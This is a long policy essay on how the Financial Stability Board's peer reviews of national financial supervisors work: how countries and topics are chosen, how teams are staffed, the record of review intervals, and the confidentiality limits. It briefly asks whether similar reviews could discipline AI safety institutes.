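# Financial Stability Board peer reviews of national financial supervisors, and whether such reviews would discipline AI safety institutes

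## What the Financial Stability Board is and what its peer reviews are

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body through which the finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors of the largest economies coordinate their rules for banks, insurers, investment funds and markets. The Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of major economies, created it in April 2009, during the global financial crisis. Since 2010 the FSB has run regular peer reviews, in which officials from several members examine how another member, or the membership as a whole, has carried out agreed financial reforms. The FSB publishes their report, but its recommendations have no legal force.

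A financial supervisor is a national authority, such as BaFin in Germany or FINMA in Switzerland, that checks whether banks and other financial firms follow the rules and manage their risks. Its staff read the accounts and risk reports that firms must file, inspect firms on site and question managers. They can usually order a bank to hold more capital, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses, or to give up a line of business. Writing the rules is a separate task called regulation, although in many countries one authority does both. Much of a supervisor's work is not public because it involves confidential information about individual firms, so outsiders may learn that supervision was weak only when a bank fails.

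In the crisis of 2007–2008, weak supervision in one country became a problem for others. In the foreword to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair who led the review, recalls how the collapse of a few large firms spread across the world and drew governments and central banks into costly rescues. Another concern was regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm moves its business to the jurisdiction with the most lenient regime, often one that has failed to carry out a reform it agreed to. At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, the G20 leaders promised to raise standards together and to have their national authorities apply them consistently. Each government then had an interest in how well the others regulated and supervised, and needed a way to find out.

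### Members, legal status and organs

The FSB's members come from the European Union and 24 countries and jurisdictions: the 19 countries of the G20, plus Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. International institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also belong, as do the standard-setting bodies, the specialist committees that write most of the detailed international rules. These include the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which covers banks, and similar bodies for insurance and securities markets. The FSB also has six regional consultative groups for countries outside its membership, which reached 65 further jurisdictions according to an older FSB press release reprinted by FF News.

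Under its Charter, which the members revised in 2012, the FSB's activities and decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. A government that agrees to a reform in the FSB and then fails to enact it breaks only a political promise. Quarles says the FSB respects each jurisdiction's freedom to decide when and how to implement a recommendation, and relies on the expectation that members will carry out what they approved by consensus.

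The Plenary, made up of senior officials from the FSB's members, takes the FSB's decisions. It endorses the plan of peer reviews once a year and makes the final decision on every report. A country keeps its seat in the Plenary while it is under review. The Standing Committee on Standards Implementation (the standards committee) manages the programme. It selects the countries and subjects, approves the terms of reference that set a review's scope, and debates each draft before the Plenary sees it. Ryozo Himino, deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, chaired the committee at the time of the 2025 monitoring review. The Secretariat, the FSB's permanent staff in Basel, supports the experts whom members lend to a review and leads the drafting.

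The same authorities therefore design the reviews, staff them, undergo them and approve the results. Reviewers who run a supervisory agency at home know where such agencies tend to be weak, which an outside auditor might take years to learn, and they also know that they will be reviewed themselves.

### The commitment to undergo review

FSB members agree to peer review when they accept the Charter. The *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews*, last revised in March 2017 (FSB, 2017), sets out the guidelines for the whole process. As the Handbook presents it, Article 6.1 of the Charter commits members to pursue financial stability, keep their financial sectors open and transparent, implement international financial standards and undergo periodic peer reviews.

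A second document, the *Framework for Strengthening Adherence to International Standards* of January 2010, supplies the reasoning. The FSB wanted all countries to follow international standards, including those outside its membership, and it could hardly press others to do so while its own members fell short. The members therefore undertook to "lead by example". The FSB's *Leading by Example* page lists four promises:

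- to implement international financial standards;
- to undergo an assessment every five years under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), the examination of a country's financial system by the IMF and the World Bank;
- to disclose how far they adhere to the standards, notably by publishing the detailed assessments that the IMF and the World Bank prepare;
- to undergo periodic peer reviews that draw on the FSAP reports, among other evidence.

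In its Handbook, the FSB calls peer review a condition of membership, and on its page *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, it calls peer review an obligation of membership. But the Handbook contains no procedure for suspending or expelling a member that refuses a review.

All 24 member countries and jurisdictions have nonetheless gone through at least one country review, beginning with Mexico in 2010, and the FSB has scheduled the first review of the European Union for 2026. Members have been less reliable about completing FSAPs every five years. In the FSB's table of May 2024, the last completed assessment was more than five years old for ten of the 25 entries, although several of those members had a new one under way or due that year. Argentina's dated from 2013, and the FSB attributes the delay to the country's IMF lending programme, which made scheduling difficult. The IMF also requires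 an FSAP every five years from 32 jurisdictions with systemically important financial sectors, a list that includes every FSB member jurisdiction except Argentina and South Africa. Some large economies have therefore been years late in meeting an obligation even though the IMF, a stronger institution than the FSB, also imposes it.

### Country reviews and thematic reviews

A country review covers one jurisdiction and typically one or two topics. The reviewers look at how well particular regulatory or supervisory policies work there and at what the authorities have done, or plan to do, about the most important recommendations from the last FSAP. They may also look at a subject that the FSAP left out, such as a major national reform, if it is timely for the country and of interest to the other members.

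A thematic review examines how all FSB members have implemented a single standard or policy. A recent example is the FSB's review of public backstop funding. When a large bank fails, the authorities may need to keep it supplied with cash while they restructure it or wind it down, and they turn to a public backstop if private money runs out. The sixth attribute of the FSB's standard for dealing with failing financial firms, the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes*, covers such funding. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the FSB announced in February 2026 that it would examine how far members had implemented that attribute and the related guidance. The FSB published the report on 9 October 2026. In a summary on its *Reports to the G20* page, it says that members need to do further work if this way of handling the failure of large banks is to remain credible.

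In a thematic review, the reviewers can also recommend that the body responsible for a standard change it. If many countries fail to implement a rule, or implement it without the intended effect, the rule itself may be at fault. The reviewers can also study an area that has no international standard yet and recommend writing one, though the review itself doesn't create standards.

In the Handbook the FSB gives its peer reviews four objectives:

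1. to exchange information on regulatory, supervisory and other financial policies and to receive feedback from peers on how effectively members implement them;
2. to evaluate whether members keep their commitments under Article 6.1 on financial stability, openness and transparency, and international standards;
3. to foster a "race to the top", in which members compete to have effective policies;
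4. to assess whether the standards and policies achieve their intended results.

These aims can conflict. Feedback among colleagues works best when the authority under review admits its difficulties, but evaluating whether it has kept its promises gives it a reason to present itself well. Only the second objective amounts to holding a member to account, and the third depends on members caring how they compare with others. The FSB qualifies the fourth, since what reviewers can learn about results depends on the topic, the depth of the review and how long the reform has been in effect. It also asks the standards committee to state each review's objectives in the terms of reference, so two reviews under the same Handbook may have rather different aims.

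A country review is narrower than an FSAP, in which IMF and World Bank staff examine the financial system as a whole, including its weak points, and may assess in detail how far the country observes a given standard. The review usually falls between two FSAPs and covers a small part of the FSAP's agenda, often to see what the authorities have done about earlier advice. The FSB states that reviewers do not analyse the whole financial system, assess its current vulnerabilities or judge whether the country complies with international standards, and they award no grades.

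That division of labour avoids duplication, which the FSB names as a principle of the programme. It also means that a favourable country review is only weak evidence of good supervision overall, because a jurisdiction might do well on the one or two topics in the terms of reference and have serious problems elsewhere that the reviewers had no mandate to look for.

### The five stages of a review

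Both kinds of review pass through the same five stages. The durations below are those that the FSB gives in the Handbook.

| Stage | What happens | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation | The standards committee chooses countries and themes, and the Plenary endorses the plan each year | Ongoing |
| Preparation | The committee settles the terms of reference, its chair selects the team, and the authorities answer a questionnaire | 3–5 months |
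| Consultation | The team discusses the answers with the authorities, visiting them in a country review, and the Secretariat leads the drafting of a report | 2–4 months |
| Evaluation | The committee debates and revises the draft, the Plenary approves it, and the FSB publishes it | 2–3 months |
| Follow-up | The committee receives an update on the recommendations one to two years later, and the FSB passes on lessons to other bodies | Ongoing |

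The three middle stages take seven to twelve months in total. Elsewhere in the Handbook, the FSB tells prospective team members to expect a country review to take about six to nine months and a thematic review nine to twelve. The backstop review fits this pattern. Its report came seven and a half months after the public announcement, which invited outside comments and so came after some of the preparation.

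Country reviews have sometimes taken longer. According to the FSB's schedule, the second review of the Netherlands began in 2024 and produced a report in November 2025, at least ten months later. The second reviews of Indonesia and the United Kingdom began in 2019 and ended in February and April 2021, respectively, a period that included the first year of the pandemic. A year's wait for findings matters little when the review covers a banking law that stays in force for a decade, but it matters more when the subject changes within months.

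The March 2017 Handbook appears to remain in force. The FSB's *Peer Reviews* page refers readers to it without mentioning a newer edition, and an FSB background document for the backstop review cites an April 2017 edition, although the text itself is dated March. A working group laid the basis for the FSB's peer review guidelines in December 2009, and the FSB revised them in 2011, 2014, 2015 and 2017.

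Further changes may come. In 2025, at the request of South Africa, then G20 president, the FSB began a strategic review of how it monitors reforms, led by Quarles. When it announced his appointment, the FSB (2025) said that the final report would assess its monitoring tools and processes. His interim report described a worrying trend of delayed or stalled implementation and recommended that the G20 and the FSB consider ways to strengthen monitoring. In its annual report for 2025, the FSB (2026) called better monitoring a key priority. The strategic review's second report, published later in 2026, instead deals with how the FSB's way of developing policy could make implementation more likely. The process should therefore still be judged by the 2017 rules, even though the FSB has doubts about how well its monitoring works.

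Several governments now have AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. A capability trigger is the agreed level of capability at which a measure such as a halt to training takes effect. Would non-binding reviews by its foreign counterparts make an institute test rigorously and report honestly when a system had reached such a trigger?

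## How countries, topics and standards are chosen for review

Before a peer review begins, the FSB chooses the country or theme, the topics and the standard the reviewers will apply. The authority under review has a say in some of these choices and could use it to keep its weakest area out of the review.

### Choosing countries and themes

In the Handbook, the FSB asks the standards committee to schedule country reviews based on known weaknesses in a jurisdiction's reforms, any major reform that would benefit from feedback, and the dates of FSAPs and other assessments. It does not weight these factors and wants the committee to apply them in a "flexible, non-mechanical manner". The committee can also change the schedule during the year.

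In practice, the FSAP calendar seems to explain most of the order of reviews. All seven reviews that the FSB launched in 2025 or planned for 2026 come one or two years after an FSAP that the IMF had finished or expected to finish. Of the eight jurisdictions the FSB has put off until 2027 or later, six had an FSAP due in 2026 or 2027. The time since the last review appears to matter less. France, first reviewed in July 2017, had its second review in 2024, while Australia has not had one since September 2011. Following the FSAP calendar lets reviewers check on fairly recent recommendations, but a late FSAP can delay the peer review.

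For thematic reviews, the committee starts with the reforms that the G20 considers most critical for global stability and reviews each one once members have made enough progress in carrying it out. It also looks for subjects where monitoring has already found gaps, particularly if the FSB wrote the standard or the standard applies across banking, insurance and securities. One example is the 2025 review of crypto-asset rules, in which the FSB found gaps and inconsistencies among members. The committee expects to run one or two thematic reviews a year and keeps a list of candidate subjects for the next two years.

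The FSB leaves a thematic review to a standard-setting body if the subject falls entirely within that body's remit and the body has a peer review procedure comparable to the FSB's. The Basel Committee would therefore normally review a standard that applies only to banks.

### Settling the topics of a country review

For a country review, the committee first looks for a G20 reform in which the country has shown gaps and which no other process monitors adequately. It then considers FSAP recommendations and timely subjects outside the FSAP. It may review only part of a standard or recommendation.

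Committee members and the Secretariat suggest topics. The Secretariat consults the jurisdiction, IMF staff and, where appropriate, World Bank staff, then drafts terms of reference containing several possible topics. The FSB says the jurisdiction is consulted "to agree on the scope of the review", but the committee is responsible for selecting the topics and approving the final text. The Secretariat asks members to nominate experts only after the committee has selected the topics, so the experts in a country review have no say in what they examine.

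The reviewed authority can influence the choice of topic in several ways. It knows its weak spots better than the Secretariat does, and it can argue that a topic is premature because a reform is pending, or redundant because the IMF is already looking at it. If the topic lies outside the FSAP, the Handbook calls for the jurisdiction's agreement in advance "as necessary", which is less than a veto but would make it awkward to impose a topic the jurisdiction opposes. A country with a seat on the standards committee also takes part in the final decision, since the Handbook does not require a member to withdraw while the committee settles the scope of that member's review.

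However, other members can propose topics that the country would rather avoid, and the IMF staff know what their examination found. The terms of reference must summarise the main findings of the last FSAP and explain why each topic is included, so a committee member can notice if a serious finding is missing from the options. But all these checks happen inside the FSB. The Handbook does not require the FSB to publish the options the committee rejects, and an outsider cannot tell whether an authority talked the Secretariat out of an uncomfortable subject.

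The published topics have become narrower. The United Kingdom's 2013 review covered the macroprudential framework (the rules for containing risk across the whole financial system), the supervision of individual firms and the oversight of clearing houses, as the FSB's *Peer Review Reports* page shows. Saudi Arabia's 2015 review also had three topics, according to the FSB. In the second round, the FSB examined only pay rules in the United Kingdom and only derivatives reforms in Indonesia. Later reviews covered investment funds in Brazil, crypto-assets in France and Türkiye, and resilience to cyber-attacks in Spain and the Netherlands.

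Most of these subjects are fairly distant from ordinary bank supervision. The FSB's rule against duplication is a simpler explanation for this than lobbying by the reviewed authorities, though lobbying could also account for it. The IMF and the Basel Committee already monitor banking closely, so a committee looking for reforms that nobody else monitors will tend to choose other subjects. Using one subject for several countries also saves effort, and the Handbook allows for a roster of experts on topics likely to recur.

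### Terms of reference and benchmarks

The terms of reference for a country review describe how far the jurisdiction has implemented G20 reforms and set out the review's topics and timetable. They also name the international standards or guidance that the reviewers will use to judge progress, and any existing assessment method. Thematic reviews need more technical preparation, so the Secretariat normally drafts their terms of reference with help from the review team or an FSB working group. The committee can leave jurisdictions out of a thematic review only in exceptional cases, where the subject is relevant to only some members.

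For the crypto-asset review, the FSB (2025) named two sets of its own high-level recommendations as the benchmark. One covers crypto-asset markets and activities, and the other covers global stablecoins, which are crypto-assets designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

With an agreed text, reviewers cannot invent demands as they go, and a government can hardly reject a standard that it helped to approve. But reviewers may learn little about matters that the text covers vaguely or not at all. If a standard requires a supervisor to have the power to order a bank to raise capital, the country can meet it by passing a law, even if the supervisor rarely dares to use the power. High-level recommendations also give reviewers little basis for measuring effectiveness. If no international standard exists, reviewers have to rely on comparisons with other countries and on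 their own judgement.

### The promised pace and the record

The FSB promises in its Handbook to conduct around three country reviews a year and to review every member within eight years. It did so in the first round, publishing the reports over about seven and a half years, from September 2010 to February 2018.

The second round began in 2019 with five launches. The FSB lists none for 2020, 2021 or 2022, two for 2023, three each for 2024 and 2025, and four planned for 2026. That makes 17 launches in eight years, or 2.1 a year, with eight jurisdictions left over. The shortfall comes entirely from the three years without launches, which largely coincide with the pandemic. Since 2023 the FSB has kept to its target but has not made up the lost time. The launch years in an older schedule, published while the reviews of Brazil and France were under way, are unchanged in the July 2026 version.

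The interval between a country's first and second reports measures more directly how often peers review an authority. The dates below come from the FSB, except the date for Türkiye's second report, which appeared on the FSB page by 1 December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | First report | Second report | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | April 2014 | July 2020 | 6.3 |
| Indonesia | February 2014 | February 2021 | 7.0 |
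| South Africa | February 2013 | March 2020 | 7.1 |
| France | July 2017 | December 2024 | 7.4 |
| Brazil | April 2017 | November 2024 | 7.6 |
| United Kingdom | September 2013 | April 2021 | 7.6 |
| Mexico | September 2010 | March 2020 | 9.5 |
| Türkiye | November 2015 | 2026 | 10–11 |
| Netherlands | November 2014 | November 2025 | 11.0 |
| Switzerland | January 2012 | February 2024 | 12.1 |
| Italy | March 2011 | January 2024 | 12.8 |
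| Spain | March 2011 | November 2025 | 14.7 |

The mean gap is about 9.5 years, or 9.4 without Türkiye. The gap was under eight years for six of the twelve jurisdictions, so the promise seems to have been kept for half of them.

That figure makes the programme look better than it is because it leaves out the jurisdictions still waiting for a second report. China's review began in 2025 and was still among the FSB's plans for 2026, according to Starling Insights, but the FSB had not listed a report by the start of December. Twelve jurisdictions, including China, have had one report but no second. Each has waited more than eight years, and the average wait so far is 11.2 years. Even if the FSB published all twelve reports this month, the mean gap for the whole membership would be 10.3 years. If the FSB launched three reviews a year, the last of the eight postponed reviews would start in 2029.

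The United States is among those eight. Its only report dates from August 2013, so a second is very unlikely to appear within 14 years of the first. Even the promised interval would be very long for AI safety institutes. The earliest date from late 2023, so none has existed for half of an eight-year cycle.

### The topics chosen and the failures that followed

The 2013 review of the United States covered systemic risk oversight, the supervision of financial market infrastructures such as clearing houses, and insurance supervision, according to an FSB announcement reprinted by the research site beSpacific. These topics made sense after 2008, when the government rescued the insurer AIG and regulators discovered how little they knew about risks that spread between firms. The reviewers found good progress on the first two topics, according to *FSB publishes peer review of the United States*,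 a summary by the Australian university law centre UNSW CLMR. They also noted that American supervision was complex and fragmented.

Ten years later, in 2023, three mid-sized American banks failed. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and it failed in March when depositors rushed to withdraw. Signature Bank and First Republic failed within weeks. The three topics of the 2013 US review did not include the supervision of individual banks, although the committee chose that topic for the United Kingdom the same year. Systemic risk oversight was the closest of the three, since many banks were exposed to rising interest rates at once.

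It would be unfair to expect reviewers in 2013 to foresee this failure, and part of the cause did not yet exist. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, argues that decisions by the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made the failure possible. "Tailoring" refers to the lighter requirements for mid-sized banks that the board adopted in 2019. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, instead emphasizes its supervisors' reporting practices. She commissioned a report on the failure and said that its early results supported her call for new practices (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

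This disagreement affects how much a better choice of topic could have achieved. Foreign reviewers could have compared the 2019 rules with international standards, because the rules were public. They would have found it much harder to detect a fault in how supervisors reported problems to one another. In either case, the FSB would have had to conduct the review at the right time. On an eight-year cycle, the second American report would have come out around August 2021, after the Federal Reserve Board had loosened the rules and 19 months before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The committee probably would not have picked bank supervision, given that it picked pay rules for the British review published in April 2021.

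In Switzerland the FSB's timing was worse. Its first report dates from January 2012, but the country's law on banks that are too big to fail took effect only that March, so the reviewers could not have seen how the law worked in practice. An eight-year cycle would have produced a second report in early 2020. Instead, the FSB reviewed the Swiss regime for global systemically important banks, those whose failure could damage the world's financial system, after Credit Suisse had collapsed in March 2023 and the government had arranged its sale to UBS. *FSB Says Swiss Standards, Not Its Own, Led to CS Chaos*, a note by the Washington consultancy FedFin, sets out this order of events. The FSB had now chosen the right topic, but its report came out eleven months after the sale.

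Two failures cannot prove that the committee chooses badly. They stand out because banks failed, and nobody would have noticed if a well-chosen topic had ever helped a supervisor prevent a failure. The FSB can also reply that country reviews are narrow by design, since the FSAP examines the rest of the system. Both countries had been through an FSAP more recently. The IMF published its Swiss report in June 2019 and its American report in August 2020.

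That reply is weaker because the FSB had left bank supervision to FSAPs, which no longer covered it in full each time. In the FSB's table of May 2024, only seven of the 25 entries have a published detailed assessment of banking supervision from their latest FSAP. In these assessments, the IMF and the World Bank grade a country against the Basel Committee's core principles. Five of the other 18 entries are euro-area countries, for which FSAPs usually no longer include such an assessment, but Switzerland and the United States are also among the 18. When Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank failed, the latest published grading of bank supervision was about nine years old for Switzerland and eight for the United States. The IMF had not necessarily ignored the subject, since an FSAP may examine parts of supervision without grading the whole.

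## Who carries out a review and who pays for it

Most reviewers in a country review work for supervisors, central banks or finance ministries in other countries. They do the review alongside their normal jobs, and their employers pay for it.

### How the FSB picks a team

The Secretariat calls for nominations and describes the expertise and experience the review needs. Members nominate volunteers, and the chair of the standards committee chooses among them. The FSB asks the chair to build the most effective team possible while keeping a balance between regions. It defines effectiveness as relevant expertise, independent judgement and the ability to deliver good work on time. It expects all members to supply reviewers regularly, as far as their resources allow. International bodies can also send experts.

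These rules leave the chair considerable freedom in choosing the team. They do not weight the criteria, require a committee vote on the team or allow the country under review to reject a reviewer. The main limit is the supply of volunteers, since the chair cannot appoint a specialist unless an authority is willing to release one.

The chair also works for an authority that other members review. Fahad Almubarak, then governor of the Saudi Central Bank, became the committee's chair in October 2021, according to Mondo Visione, a website that covers financial markets. Himino of the Bank of Japan held the post in 2025. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Japan has had a second report yet, but neither have ten other jurisdictions, so the delay is not a sign of favouritism.

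A senior official, either a member of the Plenary or someone of equal rank, leads the team. The leader conducts the policy discussions with the authorities and later presents the draft to the standards committee. The country under review names a counterpart of similar standing. The other team members divide the work according to their expertise. They help prepare the questionnaire, analyse the answers, raise further questions with the authorities and send text to the Secretariat, which leads the drafting.

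The Secretariat is also responsible for keeping reviews consistent with one another. Teams normally disband after their report, so its staff are the most likely to remember how an earlier team treated a similar weakness. This gives them more influence than one might expect from the word "support" in the FSB's rules.

### Time and money

The FSB's own estimates of team size and working time allow a rough calculation of the effort behind a review. Both exclude the Secretariat.

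| | Country review | Thematic review |
|---|---|---|
| Team members, including the leader | 3–5 | 7–8 |
| Full-time weeks per member | 5–6 | 6–8 |
| Total person-weeks | 15–30 | 42–64 |
| Period over which members work | 6–9 months | 9–12 months |
| Share of a member's time | 13–23% | 12–21% |

A country review therefore takes between a third and two-thirds of one person's working year, with each reviewer spending roughly half a day to a day a week on it. If the FSB ran the three country reviews and one or two thematic reviews it plans each year, its members would together contribute 87 to 218 person-weeks a year, equivalent to two to five full-time employees.

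The totals may be a little high, because they assume that the leader works as many weeks as everyone else, which must be hard for someone who helps to run a central bank. But the FSB's estimate of the weeks doesn't cover travel, administration, or the time that officials in all the member authorities spend reading terms of reference, questionnaires and drafts. The totals also leave out the time that the reviewed authority's staff spend answering the questionnaire.

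The FSB has no independent source of funding, so each expert's home authority pays the expert's costs, including any travel. The Bank for International Settlements, a Basel institution owned by central banks, pays most of the Secretariat's costs. The standards committee has agreed that consultants are generally unsuitable for country reviews, but the FSB may hire them to support a thematic review.

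This arrangement keeps the programme cheap, but staffing then depends on whom each authority can spare. A large central bank can easily lend a specialist for six weeks, while a small supervisor with two experts on cyber-attacks may need both at home, even though it might learn more from taking part.

With 15 to 30 person-weeks, a team can read the main laws and supervisory guidance, study the questionnaire answers, question the authorities and compare what they say with practice elsewhere. It can notice that a power is missing from the law, that two agencies do not share information or that a supervisor has no inspection plan. In the FSB's *Peer Review of Spain* (2025), for instance, the team told the securities regulator to plan regular on-site inspections.

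The same budget leaves very little time to test how supervisors behave in individual cases. To do that, reviewers would have to sample firms and follow each problem from the inspector's first note to the warning, the firm's response and any penalty. The Spanish review covered three authorities, one each for banks, securities markets and insurance. Four reviewers working five to six weeks each would have had about seven or eight person-weeks per authority for everything from reading the answers to revising the draft.

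### Three reviews in 2025

The FSB names its reviewers in the foreword to each report. The reports on Spain and the Netherlands came out three days apart in November 2025, and the FSB's *Peer Review of the Netherlands* (2025) lists the same team as the report on Spain. The table compares that team with the team that carried out the October 2025 thematic review of crypto-asset rules (FSB, 2025).

| | Spain and the Netherlands | Crypto-asset rules |
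|---|---|---|
| Leader | Jane Magill, Australian Prudential Regulation Authority | Arthur Yuen, Hong Kong Monetary Authority |
| Members from other national authorities | Banque de France; Reserve Bank of India; Türkiye's Banking Regulation and Supervision Agency | Autorité des Marchés Financiers (France); Ministry of Finance (India); Financial Services Agency (Japan); Saudi Central Bank; Monetary Authority of Singapore; Banco de España; Financial Conduct Authority (United Kingdom); Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (United States) |
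| Members from international and European institutions | None | European Central Bank; IMF; World Bank |
| Team size | 4 | 13 |
| Secretariat staff in support | 3 | 4 |

According to the FSB, Yuen is deputy chief executive of the Hong Kong authority, which suggests how senior a leader the FSB looks for. Magill had help from a second Australian official, who supported the team but was not a member.

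Spain and the Netherlands had both volunteered for a review in 2025, and the reviews covered the same topic, so it made sense to use one team. The members could compare two countries that were applying the same new European Union law. They also saved some effort, since their recommendation on analysing outside technology suppliers is worded almost identically in both reports. If the four reviewers spent the usual five or six weeks on each country, the two reviews took 40 to 48 person-weeks in total. If they spent that long on both together, each country received only 10 to 12 person-weeks, which is below the normal range.

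The crypto-asset team had 13 people, far more than the seven or eight on a typical FSB thematic review. At six to eight weeks each, they would have supplied 78 to 104 person-weeks, or about three for each of the 29 jurisdictions covered. That count treats the European Union as one jurisdiction and includes ten from outside the FSB that volunteered. The FSB reviewed only progress in putting rules in place, because evaluating how effective the rules were would have taken far longer.

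No authority had an official on both teams, although France and India both sent an official to each team, from different institutions. The teams' national officials came from 11 of the FSB's 24 member countries and jurisdictions. None came from Latin America or Africa, where the FSB has four members, but two teams are too few to show a lasting pattern. Secretariat staffing overlapped more, with Lara Douglas and Terence Choy supporting all three reviews. The standards committee discussed all three drafts in September 2025.

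### Reviewers who will be reviewed

Reviewers know that their own country will be reviewed in turn, and their employers need the goodwill of the authority under review long before then. Supervisors in different countries exchange information about international banks, negotiate standards in the same committees and may have to deal with a failing cross-border bank together over a weekend. A harsh report could make this cooperation harder. If the report leads to better supervision, all the members benefit, but only the reviewer's employer faces the resentment. Each reviewer therefore has some reason to leave unwelcome findings to somebody else.

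The roles of reviewer and reviewed overlapped in 2025. While French and Indian officials examined Spain, an official of the Banco de España, one of the authorities under review, sat on the crypto-asset team with different officials from France and India. Türkiye's banking agency supplied a reviewer for the Spanish and Dutch reviews, and a year later the FSB urged Türkiye to strengthen its rules on crypto-assets and stablecoins, according to Euronews' *FSB* (2026), a news report in Turkish. This overlap follows from asking every member both to supply reviewers and to undergo reviews, and is not improper.

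The FSB's safeguards deal with only part of the problem. The FSB asks reviewers for independent judgement and tells them not to prejudge the outcome on the basis of their own institution's policies. That is a sensible warning for officials who think every country should copy their own system, but it does little about officials who would rather not offend. The staffing rules set no waiting period between reviewing a country and being reviewed by its officials, and they don't exclude experts whose own authority is the next to be reviewed.

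Direct retaliation is probably a minor risk, however. If the chair drew four reviewers at random from the 23 other member jurisdictions, with no more than one from each, a particular jurisdiction would have about a one in six chance of being on the team. With nine or ten years between reviews, the officials involved would often have changed jobs by then. A smaller group would have less of this protection. Among ten AI safety institutes, a four-person team would include any given one of the other nine almost half the time, and with shorter intervals between reviews, officials would be more likely to remember old grievances.

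Authorities' everyday dealings with each other are harder to avoid, but they don't always encourage leniency. Because of regulatory arbitrage, officials from a country with strict rules have an interest in exposing gaps elsewhere. Hong Kong had finished its rules for both crypto-assets and stablecoins when Yuen led the thematic review, so it had good reason to want other financial centres to catch up.

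That review also offers a little evidence on whether countries that supply reviewers are treated leniently. The FSB's summary table places jurisdictions at one of five stages of progress. India and Saudi Arabia both supplied reviewers, and both are at the lowest stage for crypto-assets and for stablecoins, although Saudi Arabia prohibits crypto-asset activities altogether. The reviewers evidently were not lenient there. But the stages depend largely on whether a country has adopted a set of rules, which anyone can check, so there was little room for leniency. The United States supplied two of the 13 reviewers and appears in the table only for stablecoins. The notes to the table do not explain why it is missing from the crypto-asset column.

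The FSB defends using peer reviewers on the grounds that members learn from frank discussion with one another and have a view across different parts of the financial system. Peer reviewers also bring practical knowledge. Part of the work in Spain and the Netherlands, for example, concerned tests in which specialists attack a bank's computer systems with its consent. An official who has overseen such tests at home knows which firms tend to be unprepared and what a supervisor can realistically demand of them. A consultant might know the technology equally well but would rarely have had to decide what to do about a bank that failed such a test.

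The head of a supervisory agency may also find it easier to accept criticism from someone who runs a similar agency and has faced the same political pressures. When the team leader and their counterpart are of similar rank, the criticism reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Consultants would have conflicts of interest too, since many of them hope to sell more work to the authorities or to the banks those authorities supervise.

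These are good reasons to include peers on a team, but weaker reasons to exclude everyone else. The crypto-asset team also included staff of the IMF and the World Bank, who have no national supervisor to protect. They have less to fear from a future peer review, although they are not fully independent, because the reviewed countries' governments help govern both institutions. The team that examined Spain and the Netherlands had no such members.

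## What reviewers are allowed to see

A review team gets most of its information from the supervisor it is reviewing, which answers the questions, supplies most of the documents and hosts the visit. The team can check some of this information against published texts but has to take the rest largely on trust.

### From the questionnaire to the visit

The FSB treats questionnaire answers as the main source of information while a review team prepares. The Secretariat drafts the questions with the team, the standards committee approves them, and the authorities have two months to reply. In a country review, the questionnaire follows a standard form and covers the financial system and its regulation, what the authorities have done about earlier FSAP and peer review recommendations, and the topics in the terms of reference. A thematic review needs more detailed questions written for its subject,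 because the team has to compare answers from the whole membership.

The team can also ask for data, laws, regulations, supervisory guidance, and any assessment the authority has made of its own work. Reviewers can read a law and judge it for themselves. A self-assessment may tell them more about daily practice, but the authority chose what to include.

The authorities should also give the review team any unpublished papers from their latest FSAP, including detailed assessments and technical notes. These can contain evidence that outsiders lack. They don't help if the IMF and the World Bank left the subject out, and recent FSAPs have often not included a full grading of bank supervision.

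The team then consults the IMF and World Bank staff who carried out the FSAP, or the IMF staff who follow the country. These talks are probably the best check on the authority's account, because the IMF's staff have questioned many of the same officials at greater length and may remember which earlier assurances proved too optimistic.

For a thematic review, the FSB also posts a request for public comment on its website, as A&O Shearman reported for the review of public backstop funding. The team may consult industry associations and consumer groups. The Handbook does not require a request for public comment for country reviews, although a team may draw on market sources, academic work and meetings with private firms.

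A country review includes a brief visit, mainly to meet the authorities. The FSB sets no minimum length and wants the benefits of the visit to outweigh its cost. The team may meet banks and other market participants only if the jurisdiction agrees. These meetings could be very useful, because a bank knows how often inspectors come and whether they return to check that it has fixed a problem. But a banker may hesitate to criticise a supervisor to visitors the supervisor has agreed to let in.

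### Confidential material

The team cannot compel an authority to answer questions or produce documents. Members under review agree to cooperate promptly and to make relevant documents available "as necessary", but the Handbook sets no penalty for evasive answers. It also gives reviewers no right to see a supervisor's files on individual banks, which contain the inspection reports, internal ratings and letters to managers that would show how the supervisor treated each bank. An authority may choose to share some of these files if its national law permits.

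When an authority shares confidential material, only the review team and designated Secretariat staff may see it. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to disclose the material or use it for private advantage, even after the review ends. The FSB adapts a template agreement to each review. Some securities regulators may want extra terms on using the information for enforcement, presumably because a reviewer may work for an agency that could act on evidence of wrongdoing.

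If a review needs confidential data about firms, the national authorities collect the data and pass them to the FSB. They identify the firms only if the review cannot achieve its objectives otherwise. National law may also require the authority to get a firm's consent first. A bank in difficulty would have the most reason to refuse, so the banks that consent may be healthier than the rest. A jurisdiction can also ask the FSB to delete highly market-sensitive passages before publication, so the public may never see some of what the review team saw.

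There are good reasons for these restrictions. Depositors may rush to withdraw their money if they hear that a supervisor doubts their bank. Reviewers also come from countries whose own banks may compete with the bank whose file they would be reading, and a bank might tell its supervisor less if it expected foreign officials to read its answers. But the secrecy also protects a supervisor who has misjudged a bank.

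### Rules, application and judgement

How much these limits matter depends on what the reviewers are trying to check. Suppose a country requires every large bank to have an independent chief risk officer, an executive who monitors the bank's risks and has no part in earning its revenue. Reviewers might ask about three things:

- **The rule:** does a law or official guidance contain this requirement?
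- **Its application:** does the supervisor check that banks comply, and act when they don't?
- **The judgement:** if the supervisor has concluded that a particular bank's risk officer is strong enough to restrain its traders, is that conclusion right?

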